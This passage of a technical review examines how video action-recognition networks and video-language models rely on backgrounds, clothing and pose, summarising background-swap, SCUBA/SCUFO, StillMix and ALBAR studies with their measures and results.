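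A bias against answering "None" is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When Abdullah and colleagues gave Ovis2.5-9B ordinary UCF101 clips and replaced the right answer with "None", it chose "None" 78.7% of the time. It could reject a list of actions that did not fit the clip, but it usually failed to do so when the list included the action that the objects and setting suggested. In another test on the clips without the action, removing the suggested action from the list raised the models' accuracy, often to nearly the level they reached on real actions.

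The clips keep the usual objects and setting, so the results cannot show whether a model relies on a piano or on a concert hall. The wording of the question also affects the answers. When Abdullah and colleagues asked the models directly whether the missing action was taking place, the models tended to answer "yes" for the same clips they got wrong in the multiple-choice test (average correlation 0.388). Some errors may therefore come from a tendency to agree with the question as well as from the objects in the picture.

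## People pasted onto the wrong background

Mismatched backgrounds lowered most models' scores on animated mimes, though the animation itself may have confused the models. *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, 2022) instead changes the backgrounds of clips that show real people. Its software, the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit, cuts a person out of one clip and pastes them into the background of another. For example, it might paste someone bending backwards into the snow of a snowmobiling clip. If a network then answers "snowmobiling", the background has influenced its answer more than the person has.

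The toolkit measures background bias, a model's reliance on a person's surroundings. It runs automatically and needs no labels beyond the dataset's own.

### How the toolkit makes its clips

For each clip, the toolkit:

1. marks the pixels that belong to people in every frame, using a segmentation network;
2. removes those pixels and fills the hole with plausible surroundings, using a second network, which gives a background-only clip;
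3. places the marked pixels on a plain grey background, which gives a human-only clip;
4. pastes the marked pixels into the background-only version of a different clip, which gives a swapped clip.

The grey in the third step is the average colour of the whole dataset, because the average colour of a single clip could reveal where it was filmed. It would be green for a sports field and blue for open water.

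The new background can come from a clip of the same action, a random other action, an action with similar surroundings or one with very different surroundings. To compare surroundings, Chung and colleagues ran a scene classifier over the clips of each action and averaged its probabilities for 365 types of scene. The distance between actions A and B is the sum of the differences between these averages:

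distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + …

A "close" background comes from one of the five nearest actions, and a "far" one from the 200 most distant of the other 399.

Swapping works only if enough of both the person and the background is visible, so Chung and colleagues used only clips in which people fill between 5% and 50% of every frame. This left 5,631 of the 19,877 validation clips in Kinetics-400. They made three swapped versions of each.

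### Four measures of background bias

The toolkit reports two ratios and two percentages:

- The background-only ratio is accuracy on background-only clips divided by accuracy on the original clips.
- The human-only ratio is accuracy on human-only clips divided by accuracy on the original clips.
- Swap human accuracy is the share of swapped clips for which the network names the person's action.
- Swap background error is the share of swapped clips for which it names the background's action.

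A network with 75% accuracy on original clips and 52.5% on background-only clips has a background-only ratio of 0.7. This doesn't mean 70% of its accuracy comes from the background and 30% from the person, because a clip counts towards both ratios if the background and the person are each enough to identify the action, and towards neither if the network needs both. The swapped clips are more informative on this point because their person and background suggest different actions.

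### Results for 74 networks

Chung and colleagues tested 74 publicly available networks of 14 designs, all trained on Kinetics-400. The networks kept about 70% of their accuracy with the person removed, and about 30% with only the person visible. On clips with randomly swapped backgrounds, they predicted the person's action 16.8% of the time on average and the background's action 29.5% of the time, and all 74 predicted the background's action more often.

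The other 53.7% of answers matched neither action, so a background that conflicts with the person often leads to a third answer rather than to the action associated with the background.

The table shows five of the networks.

| Network | Original clips | Background only | Same-action swap | Random swap, person's action | Random swap, background's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSN | 71.8% | 49.0% | 60.2% | 13.3% | 28.1% |
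| TimeSformer | 78.0% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 15.6% | 28.8% |
| SlowFast | 78.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| CSN | 77.6% | 54.3% | 67.8% | 20.4% | 30.1% |
| CSN, pretrained on 65 million videos | 82.4% | 59.0% | 72.9% | 25.2% | 32.2% |

SlowFast was slightly more accurate than the ordinary CSN on original clips. After a background swap, though, CSN predicted the person's action more often than SlowFast did and the background's action less often. Choosing between them by test score would therefore select SlowFast, the network with more background bias.

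The two swap measures can also rise together. Pretraining CSN on 65 million videos raised swap human accuracy by about five points and swap background error by about two. The pretrained network got better at recognising both the person and the background, so a single "bias" score would not show both changes.

The results also depend on which action the background comes from. When it came from a similar action, SlowFast predicted the person's action for 29.2% of clips and the background's for 29.4%. When it came from a very different action, the figures were 15.4% and 40.0%. A background from a similar action often suits the person's action too, which partly explains the first result. Actions very different from most others probably have distinctive surroundings, such as snow, which would help to explain the second.

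Some design choices were associated with slightly less bias. TSN networks trained on three, five and eight frames per clip had background-only ratios of 0.694, 0.683 and 0.679. For another design, TSM, the ratio was 0.703 when the training frames came from one short stretch of the clip and 0.675 when they were spread over the whole clip. TSM and TSN had similar accuracy on original clips, but TSM had a much higher human-only ratio, perhaps because it mixes information from neighbouring frames. These differences are suggestive at best, because Chung and colleagues used networks that others had trained and could not guarantee that every other setting was the same.

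### Damage from cutting and pasting

Rough edges or odd lighting around the figure may cause some of a network's errors on swapped clips. Same-action swaps help to check this because they involve the same cutting and pasting but keep a suitable background. The five networks in the table were 8.5 to 12.7 points less accurate on these clips than on the originals. Replacing the suitable background with a random one lowered accuracy by another 47 to 51 points, so most of the loss came from the change of background.

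This check has a weakness, because a network could do well on same-action swaps by using the background alone, even if rough edges made the pasted figure hard to recognise. SlowFast scored 56.1% on background-only clips and 69.6% on same-action swaps, so the figure probably helped, although the two scores come from different selections of clips. Pasting people onto plausible backgrounds that suggest no particular action would test more directly whether pasting makes the figure harder to recognise.

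Across networks, swap human accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy on Mimetics, the collection of real mime clips, which involve no cutting or pasting. This is some evidence that the swap results are not just an artifact of the editing.

### Held objects count as background

The segmentation network marks people but not the objects they hold. When the toolkit separates the person from the background in a clip of someone drinking coffee, the human-only clip shows them lifting an empty hand, and the background-only clip still contains the mug.

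A violinist pasted into another scene has no violin and is effectively miming, so low swap human accuracy partly reflects the difficulty of recognising mime. The new background may also contain an object from its own action, such as a guitar without a guitarist. If the network then answers "playing guitar", this counts as a background error, although the network has recognised a guitar, which is part of what the label means.

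An earlier experiment suggests that the result depends heavily on where researchers draw the boundary between person and background. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez covered people with grey boxes, their ordinary network kept 0.52 of its accuracy. When they covered everything outside the boxes instead, it kept 0.61. The person was therefore slightly more useful than the background, whereas Chung and colleagues found the background more than twice as useful as the person. A box around a person includes held objects and some of the surroundings, while the toolkit's outline excludes both. The two experiments also filled the covered areas differently, and a grey box disrupts a picture more than a realistic repair does.

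Chung and colleagues mention boxes as an alternative but note that they would include unwanted background. A third option is to segment the held object separately and test it with the person, with the background, and alone. Without such a test, the ratio of 0.7 is best read as the accuracy that remains when the body is missing, not as a measure of reliance on the place.

### Scoring attribution maps with the pointing game

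Many papers on background bias use Grad-CAM maps as evidence, typically showing a few that are bright on the surroundings. The pointing game scores a set of maps by the share whose brightest point falls on a chosen target, here the person.

Chung and colleagues compared this pointing score with their own measure, swap human accuracy, on one TSN network. Across actions, the pointing score had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of the frame that people fill, while swap human accuracy had a correlation of 0.41 with it. The two scores were not strongly correlated with each other.

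Much of the 0.90 could arise by chance. If people fill half the frame, a point placed at random falls on them half the time, and if they fill a tenth, it does so a tenth of the time. A pointing score should therefore be compared with the score of a random point. With h for the pointing score and a for the share of the frame that the person fills, one simple correction is:

corrected score = (h − a) ÷ (1 − a)

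The corrected score is 0 for random points and 1 if every point falls on the person. Suppose the brightest point falls on the person in 60% of clips of one action, where people fill half the frame, and in 40% of clips of another, where they fill a tenth. The uncorrected score is higher for the first action, but the corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.33, so the brightest point falls on the person more often relative to chance in the second. The correction doesn't account for people's tendency to film their subject in the middle of the frame, so a map that was always brightest at the centre would get an inflated score.

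The ratio that Bach and colleagues used for boats and aeroplanes compares averages per pixel, which accounts for size. It also uses the whole map, while the pointing game uses only one point.

The pointing score depends on the type of map as well as on the network. Bargal and colleagues compared two kinds of map for the same network, and the two differed widely in how often their brightest point fell on or near the person.

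The Grad-CAM maps may have been faithful even though pointing scores were only weakly related to swap results. A map could correctly mark a guitarist's torso because the network uses the shirt, and the network could still fail to name the action once the guitar is gone. The comparison also uses averages over each action's clips in a single network. A stricter test would check, clip by clip, whether the network is more likely to give the same answer after the background changes when the map was bright on the person.

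Swap human accuracy also correlates with the size of the person, and the correlation of 0.41 is not negligible. A larger person covers more of the new background, which leaves less evidence against the correct action. But the swaps change the input and record the network's prediction, so they measure reliance on the background more directly than the position of a bright spot on an attribution map does.

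### Models that connect pictures with text

The networks in the toolkit's first test choose from a fixed list of actions. Zhou and colleagues, who include two of the toolkit's three designers, gave the randomly swapped clips to models that process text as well as video.

Two of these, CLIP and SigLIP2, learned from captioned pictures to give a high score to a matching picture and text. To classify a clip, a researcher writes out the name of each action and picks the one that scores highest with the picture. Both models accept a single picture, so Zhou and colleagues used the middle frame of each clip and compared the results with those of the colour network Slow-Only. In the figures below, the models chose among all 400 Kinetics actions.

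| Choice among 400 actions | Person's action | Background's action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 11.7% | 26.2% | 62.1% |
| CLIP | 4.3% | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| SigLIP2 | 4.1% | 20.0% | 75.9% |

CLIP had the lowest background error, but only because so many of its predictions matched neither the person nor the background. It predicted the background's action three and a half times as often as the person's, compared with just over twice as often for Slow-Only. CLIP and SigLIP2 take a single frame as input, which shows a pose but no movement, so they are at a disadvantage in recognising the person's action.

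Zhou and colleagues also tested the video language model InternVL3 on several frames from each clip. They gave it and the other models the same five possible answers: the person's action, the background's action and three other actions chosen at random. A model that ignored the clip would choose each answer 20% of the time.

| Choice among five answers | Person's action | Background's action | One of the three random actions |
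|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.8% | 55.4% | 8.8% |
| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% | 17.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.3% | 48.8% | 10.9% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.7% | 48.4% | 5.9% |

Slow-Only's accuracy at identifying the person's action in swapped videos tripled when the number of possible answers fell from 400 to five, so figures from the two tests are not comparable. In the five-choice test, InternVL3 had less background bias than the other models, but even its larger version chose the background's action slightly more often than the person's.

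Increasing InternVL3 from 8 billion to 78 billion parameters raised swap human accuracy by 5.4 points but lowered background error by only 0.5 points. Nearly all the gain came from fewer random answers, which suggests that the larger model was better at ruling out actions that matched nothing in the clip, but hardly better at choosing the person's action over the one the background suggested. Giving the model more frames raised swap human accuracy and lowered background error, so it did help with that choice.

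Some backgrounds mislead CLIP much more often than others. CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89.1% of the clips whose background came from that action, but it never named the background's action when the background came from "dancing ballet", "playing clarinet" or "washing feet". Zhou and colleagues explain that a clarinettist can play almost anywhere, whereas a weather studio is distinctive. CLIP still named the person's action for only about 11% of the clips with those three backgrounds, so most of its answers matched neither the person nor the background. The groups are also small, and the weather forecast percentages are consistent with a group of 55 clips.

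### Asking a model to ignore the background

Users can't easily retrain a large video language model, but they can change the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested several prompts on GPT-4o mini, again with five possible answers.

| Prompt | Person's action | Background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 39.1% | 51.4% |
| Neutral question, with "a video of a human" before each answer | 33.9% | 46.7% |
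| Consider only the person | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Consider only the background | 35.8% | 53.0% |
| Best of 20 prompts written by GPT-4.1 | 46.7% | 41.6% |

The instruction to consider only the person lowered background error by 4.4 points. (Zhou and colleagues give 4.75 points in their text, but that figure matches the change for the prompt with the added phrase.) The added phrase made the model less likely to name either action, so its lower background error was not an improvement, and reporting that figure alone would make a worse prompt look better.

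Telling GPT-4o mini to consider only the background also had little effect. It still chose the person's action for more than a third of clips, either because it could not separate the evidence of the person from that of the background or because it did not follow the instruction consistently.

The researchers searched for better prompts by having GPT-4.1 propose a prompt, telling it how that prompt scored on a quarter of the clips, and repeating this 20 times. They then measured performance on the other three quarters. The best prompt asked the model to ignore where the video takes place and judge by the person's movements. Other prompts with almost the same meaning did no better than the neutral question, and swap human accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 46.7% across the 20 prompts. A gain that depends so much on wording may not carry over to another model or set of clips.

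### The cost of ignoring the background

Training can reduce background bias more than prompting can, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary clips. Zhou and colleagues measured both bias and accuracy in versions of Slow-Only that they trained from scratch on 50 Kinetics actions.

One version, which had also done slightly better on mimes, received only the cut-out person. Another had two branches, one for the whole clip and one for the cut-out person, and combined their features partway through the network. A third, called Weighted Focus, learned a number α between −1 and 1 for each clip. It multiplied features at the person's position by 1 + α and features elsewhere by 1 − α, so α = 1 would remove the background.

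The researchers trained each version twice, once on ordinary clips alone and once with an equal number of added clips in which they had pasted people onto unrelated photographs of places. Each cell in the table gives the result without the added clips, then the result with them.

| Network | Ordinary clips | Swapped clips, person's action | Swapped clips, background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 49.9% → 46.6% | 9.6% → 14.7% | 23.4% → 14.4% |
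| Person only | 23.5% → 23.3% | 23.3% → 21.9% | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Two branches | 51.5% → 43.0% | 12.8% → 23.2% | 19.8% → 8.6% |
| Weighted Focus | 52.0% → 23.9% | 12.8% → 22.5% | 19.6% → 1.9% |

The person-only network never received the background, so it predicted the background's action for about 2% of swapped clips, the rate expected from guessing among 50 actions. Its accuracy was about 23% on both ordinary and swapped clips, because they look much the same without the background.

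Reducing bias did not always lower accuracy. Without the added clips, the two-branch network and Weighted Focus did better than Slow-Only on all three measures. Both had extra parts and received the person's outline, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the improvement. Still, Slow-Only had evidently missed useful information about the person.

The added clips had a much larger effect, but also a clear drawback. With them, Weighted Focus performed much like the person-only network on every measure, probably because it had learned to set α near 1 and discard the background. The two-branch network named the person's action about as often as the person-only network did, and was almost 20 points more accurate on ordinary clips.

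Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the background misleads. Let q again be the share of clips in which the setting matches the action. The two versions of the two-branch network would have these accuracies:

without added clips: 51.5q + 12.8(1 − q)

with added clips: 43.0q + 23.2(1 − q)

They are equal at q = 0.55, so the added clips improve overall accuracy only if more than about 45% of backgrounds are mismatched, which is rare in ordinary video. The case for adding them is stronger if errors on unusual clips are especially harmful, as they might be with a camera used to detect falls.

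This calculation assumes that pasted clips behave like real mismatches, but testing on them may overstate how well the method works. The added training clips contain cut-out figures, as the test clips do, so the network may have adapted to the edges of the cut-outs. On Mimetics, which contains real mimes, the added clips raised the two-branch network's accuracy only from 8.3% to 10.9%.

*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) used the toolkit's measures to test a method that leaves the training clips whole. Two networks were trained together. One received clips with shuffled frames or one repeated frame, so it had to rely on static cues. The main network, a TimeSformer, received ordinary clips and learned to produce features statistically independent of the other network's. A further loss discouraged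 the main network from representing the scene.

| | UCF101, ordinary training | UCF101, new method | 32 Kinetics actions, ordinary training | 32 Kinetics actions, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.8% | 91.6% | 80.9% | 73.9% |
| Background-only ratio | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Swap human accuracy | 19.6% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 14.6% |
| Swap background error | 32.7% | 27.5% | 36.3% | 29.4% |

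Bias fell on both datasets. Accuracy barely changed on UCF101 but fell seven points on the Kinetics actions. The larger drop is surprising because people find these 32 actions hard to recognise when the frames are out of order, so a method that favours movement should suit them. One possible reason is that the TimeSformer had already been trained on Kinetics, including these actions, so its accuracy had further to fall when additional training discouraged it from using their usual backgrounds.

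The ordinary network kept 0.77 of its accuracy with no person in the clip, even though human viewers need the order of events to recognise these actions.

Kobayashi and colleagues doubt that the human-only ratio is a suitable measure. The ratio was lower on the Kinetics actions when they added the loss that discourages the model from representing the scene, although that loss reduced background bias by other measures. They suspect that a person on a flat colour background is too unlike normal video for the result to be very informative.

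### Actions that only the scene suggests

Video language models can describe a clip freely, which allows a different kind of error. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) call it action-scene hallucination in *MASH-VLM*, in which a model reports an action because the scene suggests it, or a scene because the action suggests it. Models reported skiing when shown an empty, snow-covered mountain, and a boxing ring when shown people boxing in a library. The toolkit's measures would miss the error about the scene in the boxing example because they record only the action.

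To measure both errors, Bae and colleagues collected 1,320 YouTube videos for a benchmark called UNSCENE. In 719 of them, people do something unusual for the place, such as kicking a ball on a basketball court. The other 601 show places with nobody in them. These are real videos, so cutting and pasting cannot explain the results. Each test pairs a yes-or-no question whose right answer is "yes" with one whose right answer is "no", and a model must get both right. Random guessing would pass 25% of the tests on average, and always answering "yes" would pass none.

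| Model | Empty scene, action | Unusual setting, action | Unusual setting, scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2 | 30.8% | 42.0% | 51.0% |
| ST-LLM | 24.8% | 44.4% | 36.3% |
| MASH-VLM | 54.9% | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The researchers' own model, MASH-VLM, represents a clip with one set of tokens for places and another for moments, and prevents the two sets from exchanging information directly. It had the best average score by a wide margin, but the improvement came from naming scenes and from empty places. It did worse than both older models on actions in unusual settings, the test most similar to the swapped clips. Its tokens for moments include a summary of each whole frame, so they may still reveal the place.

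Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, examined how the strength of the association affects such errors. They calculated how often each action occurs in each scene in a collection of household videos, then asked models about actions that are common in a scene but absent from the clip, such as cooking in a clip of a kitchen where nobody cooks. They did the same for objects. They asked each question in a positive and a negative form to allow for models that tend to answer "yes".

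In the scene test, ten open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 78% to 92% of the time about actions that occurred, but 39% to 73% of the time about actions that did not. Objects misled the models more than scenes did, with 28% to 51% accuracy on actions that did not occur.

For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, Chen and colleagues divided the absent actions into four groups by how often they appear with the scene or object. Guessing would give 50%.

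| How often the absent action accompanies the cue | Accuracy, scene as cue | Accuracy, object as cue |
|---|---|---|
| Least often | 66.2% | 57.3% |
| | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| | 47.6% | 25.0% |
| Most often | 48.6% | 22.9% |

A stronger association generally went with more errors, as one would expect from a shortcut. But an action can be frequent in a kitchen either because it belongs there, like cooking, or because people do it everywhere, like picking something up. Chen and colleagues separated these with pointwise mutual information:

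PMI = log (frequency of the action in this scene ÷ frequency of the action overall)

PMI is high for an action that is much more common in a given scene than elsewhere. When actions that are among the most frequent in a scene were missing, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly rejected 66.6% of those with high PMI but only 41.7% of those with low PMI. It therefore falsely reported everyday actions more often than actions typical of the scene. Chen and colleagues suggest that a distinctive action such as cooking requires clearer visual evidence. Some apparent scene bias in video language models may be a general tendency to report common actions.

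A person's movement can also create a false expectation. Chen and colleagues cut diving clips short and asked whether the diver entered the water. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 80.4% of the time when the clip stopped after 10% of the dive, but only 0.5% of the time when it stopped after 70%, with the diver still in the air. The pool was there in both cases, so the background alone cannot explain the drop.

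### Newer models and training methods

No results on the toolkit's swapped clips seem to be available for the strongest models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from general tests of motion understanding. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) reports that even the best models it compares, including Gemini 3 Pro, score below 30 on its "Action & Motion" questions. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (Zhu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) reports scores of 58.8% for GPT-5 and 56.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MotionBench, which tests details such as the order of actions and the number of repetitions. Low scores could reflect background bias, but models could also fail because they receive too few frames or miscount.

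Letting a model reason before it answers does not reliably help. When Abdullah and colleagues tested models on clips where the usual setting is present but the action is absent, the reasoning version of Kimi-VL scored 20.9% and the ordinary version 29.6%. Ovis2.5 was an exception, improving from 34.1% to 40.4% with reasoning. In their written reasoning, the models often elaborated on what the setting suggested instead of checking whether the action took place.

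More detailed training captions can worsen the problem. Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained on rich descriptions of actions wrote longer and more specific descriptions, but sometimes invented events, such as opening a drawer and taking out a bowl. It often got the objects and the room right. To reduce these errors, they inserted each action clip at a random point among unrelated background clips and trained the model to describe only the action. They also rewarded it for attending to the parts of the video most connected with the correct caption. In a human evaluation, the rate of hallucinated actions fell from 28.8% to 19.7%, and the descriptions included 75.6% of the real actions, up from 70.2%.

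However, the inserted clip still has its own background. A tennis clip placed between shots of a forest and a street still shows a tennis court, so the model can learn to describe tennis from the court alone. Breaking that link requires clips of different actions in the same place. *CounterVid* (2026) describes a way to make them with generative models, which keep a scene and create new clips of other plausible actions in it. This avoids cut-out figures and missing objects, though the generated movement may contain errors that a model could learn to recognise.

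## Clothing, pose and other still cues on the person

Pasting a swimmer onto a new background removes the pool but keeps the swimsuit and the horizontal pose. A network that recognises swimming by either of these can do well on a test of background bias without using the motion of the stroke. Its attribution map will also look reassuring because it highlights the swimmer's body, where the still cues and the movement occupy the same pixels.

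Fioresi and colleagues used integrated gradients, an attribution method that scores individual pixels, to compare two networks on an HMDB51 clip of a baseball player. Both maps were bright on the player, but only one network named the action correctly. Fioresi and colleagues suspect that the other relied on the baseball uniform, though they did not test this by changing the uniform. The example does show that two networks can have similar maps centred on the person and still give different answers.

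Foreground static bias is a model's reliance on clothing, a single pose or a held object to recognize an action. Measuring it requires clips in which the still cues and the movement don't indicate the same action.

### SCUBA, SCUFO and conflicting clips

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations in the Background*, made three kinds of test clip from HMDB51, UCF101 and Kinetics-400:

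- SCUBA clips (for "static cues in the background") keep the moving person and replace the background with a photograph of a place, a computer-generated painting or coloured stripes.
- SCUFO clips ("static cues in the foreground") repeat a single frame of a SCUBA clip, so nothing moves.
- Conflicting clips take a SCUBA clip with stripes and add a frozen person from a different action beside the moving one. In one example, a frozen tennis player appears next to someone driving a golf ball, and the correct answer is the golf action.

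A network that recognises movement should do well on SCUBA and on the conflicting clips. In a SCUFO clip the background is unrelated to the action and nothing moves, so accuracy above chance must come from the person's still appearance. Li and colleagues therefore count a low SCUFO score as good.

Contrasted accuracy combines the two scores into the share of clips that a network gets right in the SCUBA version and wrong in the SCUFO version. If a network is right on 50 of 100 SCUBA clips, and also right on the frozen versions of 20 of those, its contrasted accuracy is 30%.

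The part of the frame treated as the person differs between the datasets. For HMDB51, Li and colleagues used outlines of people drawn by annotators, which gave 256 clips. For Kinetics-400, they used two networks that marked people and prominent objects, which gave 10,190 clips. A guitar may therefore stay with the guitarist in the Kinetics clips. Crowd workers confirmed that the moving part of the SCUBA clip showed the named action in 86% of the HMDB51 clips and 85% of the Kinetics clips.

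### Networks trained to ignore the background

The table shows results on HMDB51 for Swin-T, a video transformer pretrained on Kinetics-400. ActorCutMix and FAME are training methods that paste the foreground of one clip onto the background of another. Choi and colleagues' method uses losses that remove scene information.

| Training | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | SCUFO | Conflicting clips | Contrasted accuracy |
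|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 36.6% | 27.8% |
| Choi and colleagues' losses | 74.7% | 40.0% | 20.2% | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| ActorCutMix | 74.1% | 46.8% | 22.1% | 37.0% | 28.1% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 51.4% | 26.9% | 39.6% | 29.7% |

The ordinary network correctly named the action in 20.5% of the motionless clips, about ten times the rate for guessing among 51 actions. It got 16.1% of clips right both with and without movement (its SCUBA accuracy minus its contrasted accuracy), which is more than a third of its correct SCUBA answers.

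Removing background bias did not remove foreground bias. FAME raised SCUBA accuracy by 7.5 points but contrasted accuracy by only 1.8 points, so most of the improvement was on clips that the network could also recognise from one frame. This is probably because the person's appearance is the easiest remaining cue once the background no longer predicts the label in training.

The conflicting clips support this reading. Li and colleagues also scored them with only two possible answers, the moving person's action and the frozen person's. On HMDB51, the ordinary network predicted the frozen person's action in 15% of clips, ActorCutMix in 19% and FAME in 18%. On Kinetics-400, the figures were 27% for the ordinary network and about 26% for the other two. Background training therefore made the networks slightly more susceptible to a frozen figure on HMDB51 and hardly changed them on Kinetics-400.

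One combination, the SlowFast network with Choi and colleagues' losses, did reduce SCUFO accuracy on HMDB51, from 21.7% to 11.2%. But SCUBA accuracy also fell, from 43.5% to 34.2%, and contrasted accuracy dropped by more than three points. The network had become worse at recognising actions on new backgrounds, whether or not the person moved.

Recognising an action from a SCUFO clip may not be a fault, since a golfer at the top of a swing is fair evidence of golf, even in a photograph. The conflicting clips are better evidence of a harmful bias, because a model that relies on the frozen person in them gets the answer wrong.

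### StillMix

Li and colleagues' own training method, StillMix, makes still images unreliable as a cue without cutting anything out. It works as follows:

1. A separate image network learns to name the action from single frames.
2. Frames that this network classifies easily go into a bank of 4,096 images.
3. During training, the method picks a still image from the bank and blends it into every frame of some clips.
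4. The blended clip keeps its original label.

Each blended frame is:

blended frame = λ × frame of the clip + (1 − λ) × still image

The number λ is random and usually close to 0.5, so a picture of a golfer may appear faintly over a clip of someone juggling, which is still labeled "juggling". The golfer's clothes, pose and surroundings appear with an unrelated action, so relying on them no longer reduces the training error.

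StillMix depends on keeping the clip's original label. With TSM, a convolutional video network, contrasted accuracy on HMDB51 rose from 22.0% after ordinary training to 42.1% after StillMix. Dividing the label between the clip and the still image in proportion to the blend reduced accuracy to 19.4%.

The choice of still images had a fairly small effect on Swin-T, whose contrasted accuracy was 40.3% with easily classified frames, 39.7% with random frames and 37.8% with the selection reversed. Ordinary training gave 27.8%, so the blending accounts for most of the gain. The selection helped more when the network had been pretrained only on ImageNet photographs.

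StillMix lowered Swin-T's SCUFO score on HMDB51 from 20.5% to 13.4% and raised its accuracy on ordinary clips by about one percentage point. In the two-answer test, it reduced the share of clips in which the network predicted the frozen person's action from 15% to 8%, and on Kinetics-400 from 27% to 14%. The benefit on real clips was smaller, with accuracy on a collection of Kinetics actions in unusual places rising from 60.2% to 62.5%.

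StillMix did little for UniformerV2, a stronger network, raising its contrasted accuracy only from 15.4% to 16.6%. Li and colleagues describe UniformerV2 as the best open action recognition model of the time. It builds on CLIP, which was trained on still pictures. It reached 82.9% on ordinary HMDB51 clips and 50.8% on SCUFO. Of the SCUBA clips it classified correctly, it also classified three quarters correctly from a single frame. It scored 34.1% on the conflicting clips, below the much weaker Swin-T, which suggests that its ability to recognise so many still pictures is not simply a strength.

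### What the Grad-CAM pictures add

In their supplement, Li and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps for TSM on UCF101 clips. In a clip of someone juggling balls, the ordinary network's map is bright on the grass and trees. After StillMix training, the map is bright where the hands move. The researchers conclude that StillMix helps the network learn motion and rely less on the background.

The maps give some support to the second conclusion, although a few selected examples cannot show how common the change is. The maps cannot establish the first conclusion, because the bright area contains moving hands but also the balls and a raised-arm pose that a single frame would show equally well. Li and colleagues note that the still and moving cues on a person share pixels, which made it hard to replace one and keep the other.

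The evidence that StillMix reduces foreground bias comes from the SCUFO and conflicting clips. The corresponding test for the juggling clip would repeat one frame and check whether the network still predicts "juggling balls".

### ALBAR

Fioresi and colleagues built this test into training. Their method, ALBAR, copies the middle frame of each training clip to make a motionless version, then gives both versions to the same network. The training loss has four parts:

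loss = error on the clip − a × error on the motionless clip − b × entropy on the motionless clip + c × sensitivity to the motionless clip

The numbers a, b and c weight the parts. The second part rewards the network for failing to recognize the action from a single frame. The third rewards uncertain predictions. The last, a gradient penalty, discourages large changes in the output when the motionless clip changes slightly, and makes training more stable. Unlike losses that target the scene, ALBAR needs no scene labels, and it addresses clothing and pose as well as the background.

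The table gives results for Swin-T on HMDB51, including a version trained with only the first two parts of the loss.

| Training | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | SCUFO | Conflicting clips | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 36.6% | 27.8% |
| StillMix | 74.8% | 51.8% | 13.4% | 47.4% | 40.3% |
| First two parts of ALBAR | 72.6% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 42.3% |
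| ALBAR | 72.8% | 53.5% | 1.5% | 48.1% | 53.2% |
| ALBAR with StillMix | 74.3% | 54.2% | 1.4% | 47.1% | 53.7% |

ALBAR nearly doubled contrasted accuracy but lowered accuracy on ordinary clips by about one point. The last column overstates its improvement over StillMix. On clips that contain movement, ALBAR led by 1.7 points on SCUBA and 0.8 on the conflicting clips. Most of its 13-point lead in contrasted accuracy came from giving wrong answers to motionless clips.

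A SCUFO score near zero doesn't prove that a network has stopped using still cues. The version with only two parts had a perfect SCUFO score of zero and a higher contrasted accuracy than StillMix, yet it did worse than the ordinary network on both SCUBA and the conflicting clips. Fioresi and colleagues explain that it still learned the link between still cues and actions, and used it to pick a wrong answer with high confidence when nothing moved.

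The uncertainty loss is meant to prevent this but may not fully succeed. On Kinetics-400, the full method scored 0.11% on SCUFO, less than half the 0.25% expected from guessing among 400 actions. A network that scores that far below chance probably still extracts some information about the action from a single frame. Contrasted accuracy on Kinetics rose from 25.8% to 44.7%, but SCUBA accuracy rose by less than two points.

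Better evidence comes from how much accuracy drops when a frozen person is added to the clip. The ordinary network fell 4.8 points, from 41.4% on SCUBA clips with stripes to 36.6% on the conflicting clips. StillMix fell 2.4 points. A version of ALBAR that repeats a random frame instead of the middle one fell only 0.3 points, from 50.1% to 49.8%. A motionless figure evidently has little influence on this network when someone else in the clip is moving.

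### What remains after the best method

Fioresi and colleagues found that the original UCF101 tests had understated the remaining background bias. Li and colleagues had cut people out of UCF101 with rectangular boxes, which kept some of the real background, such as snow around a skier. Fioresi and colleagues used tight outlines instead.

| Training | SCUBA with boxes | SCUBA with tight outlines |
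|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.3% | 18.8% |
| StillMix | 58.2% | 24.7% |
| ALBAR | 48.0% | 26.3% |

The change reversed the ranking of StillMix and ALBAR. Tight outlines can also remove equipment that a box would include, so the missing snow may not explain the whole drop.

Combining ALBAR and StillMix gave the best result with tight outlines, 31.2%, compared with 94.7% on ordinary UCF101 clips. On HMDB51, the same combination scored 54.2% on SCUBA and 74.3% on ordinary clips. Part of each gap comes from the artificial clips themselves, but the networks' accuracy still depends heavily on the background. On real clips from unusual places, ALBAR raised accuracy only from 57.6% to 59.8%, and the combination raised it to 60.2%.

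ALBAR is also based on the assumption that no still information should be useful, which Fioresi and colleagues list as a limitation. A network that applied this assumption strictly would ignore a violin in a violinist's hands.

### Separating still and moving features

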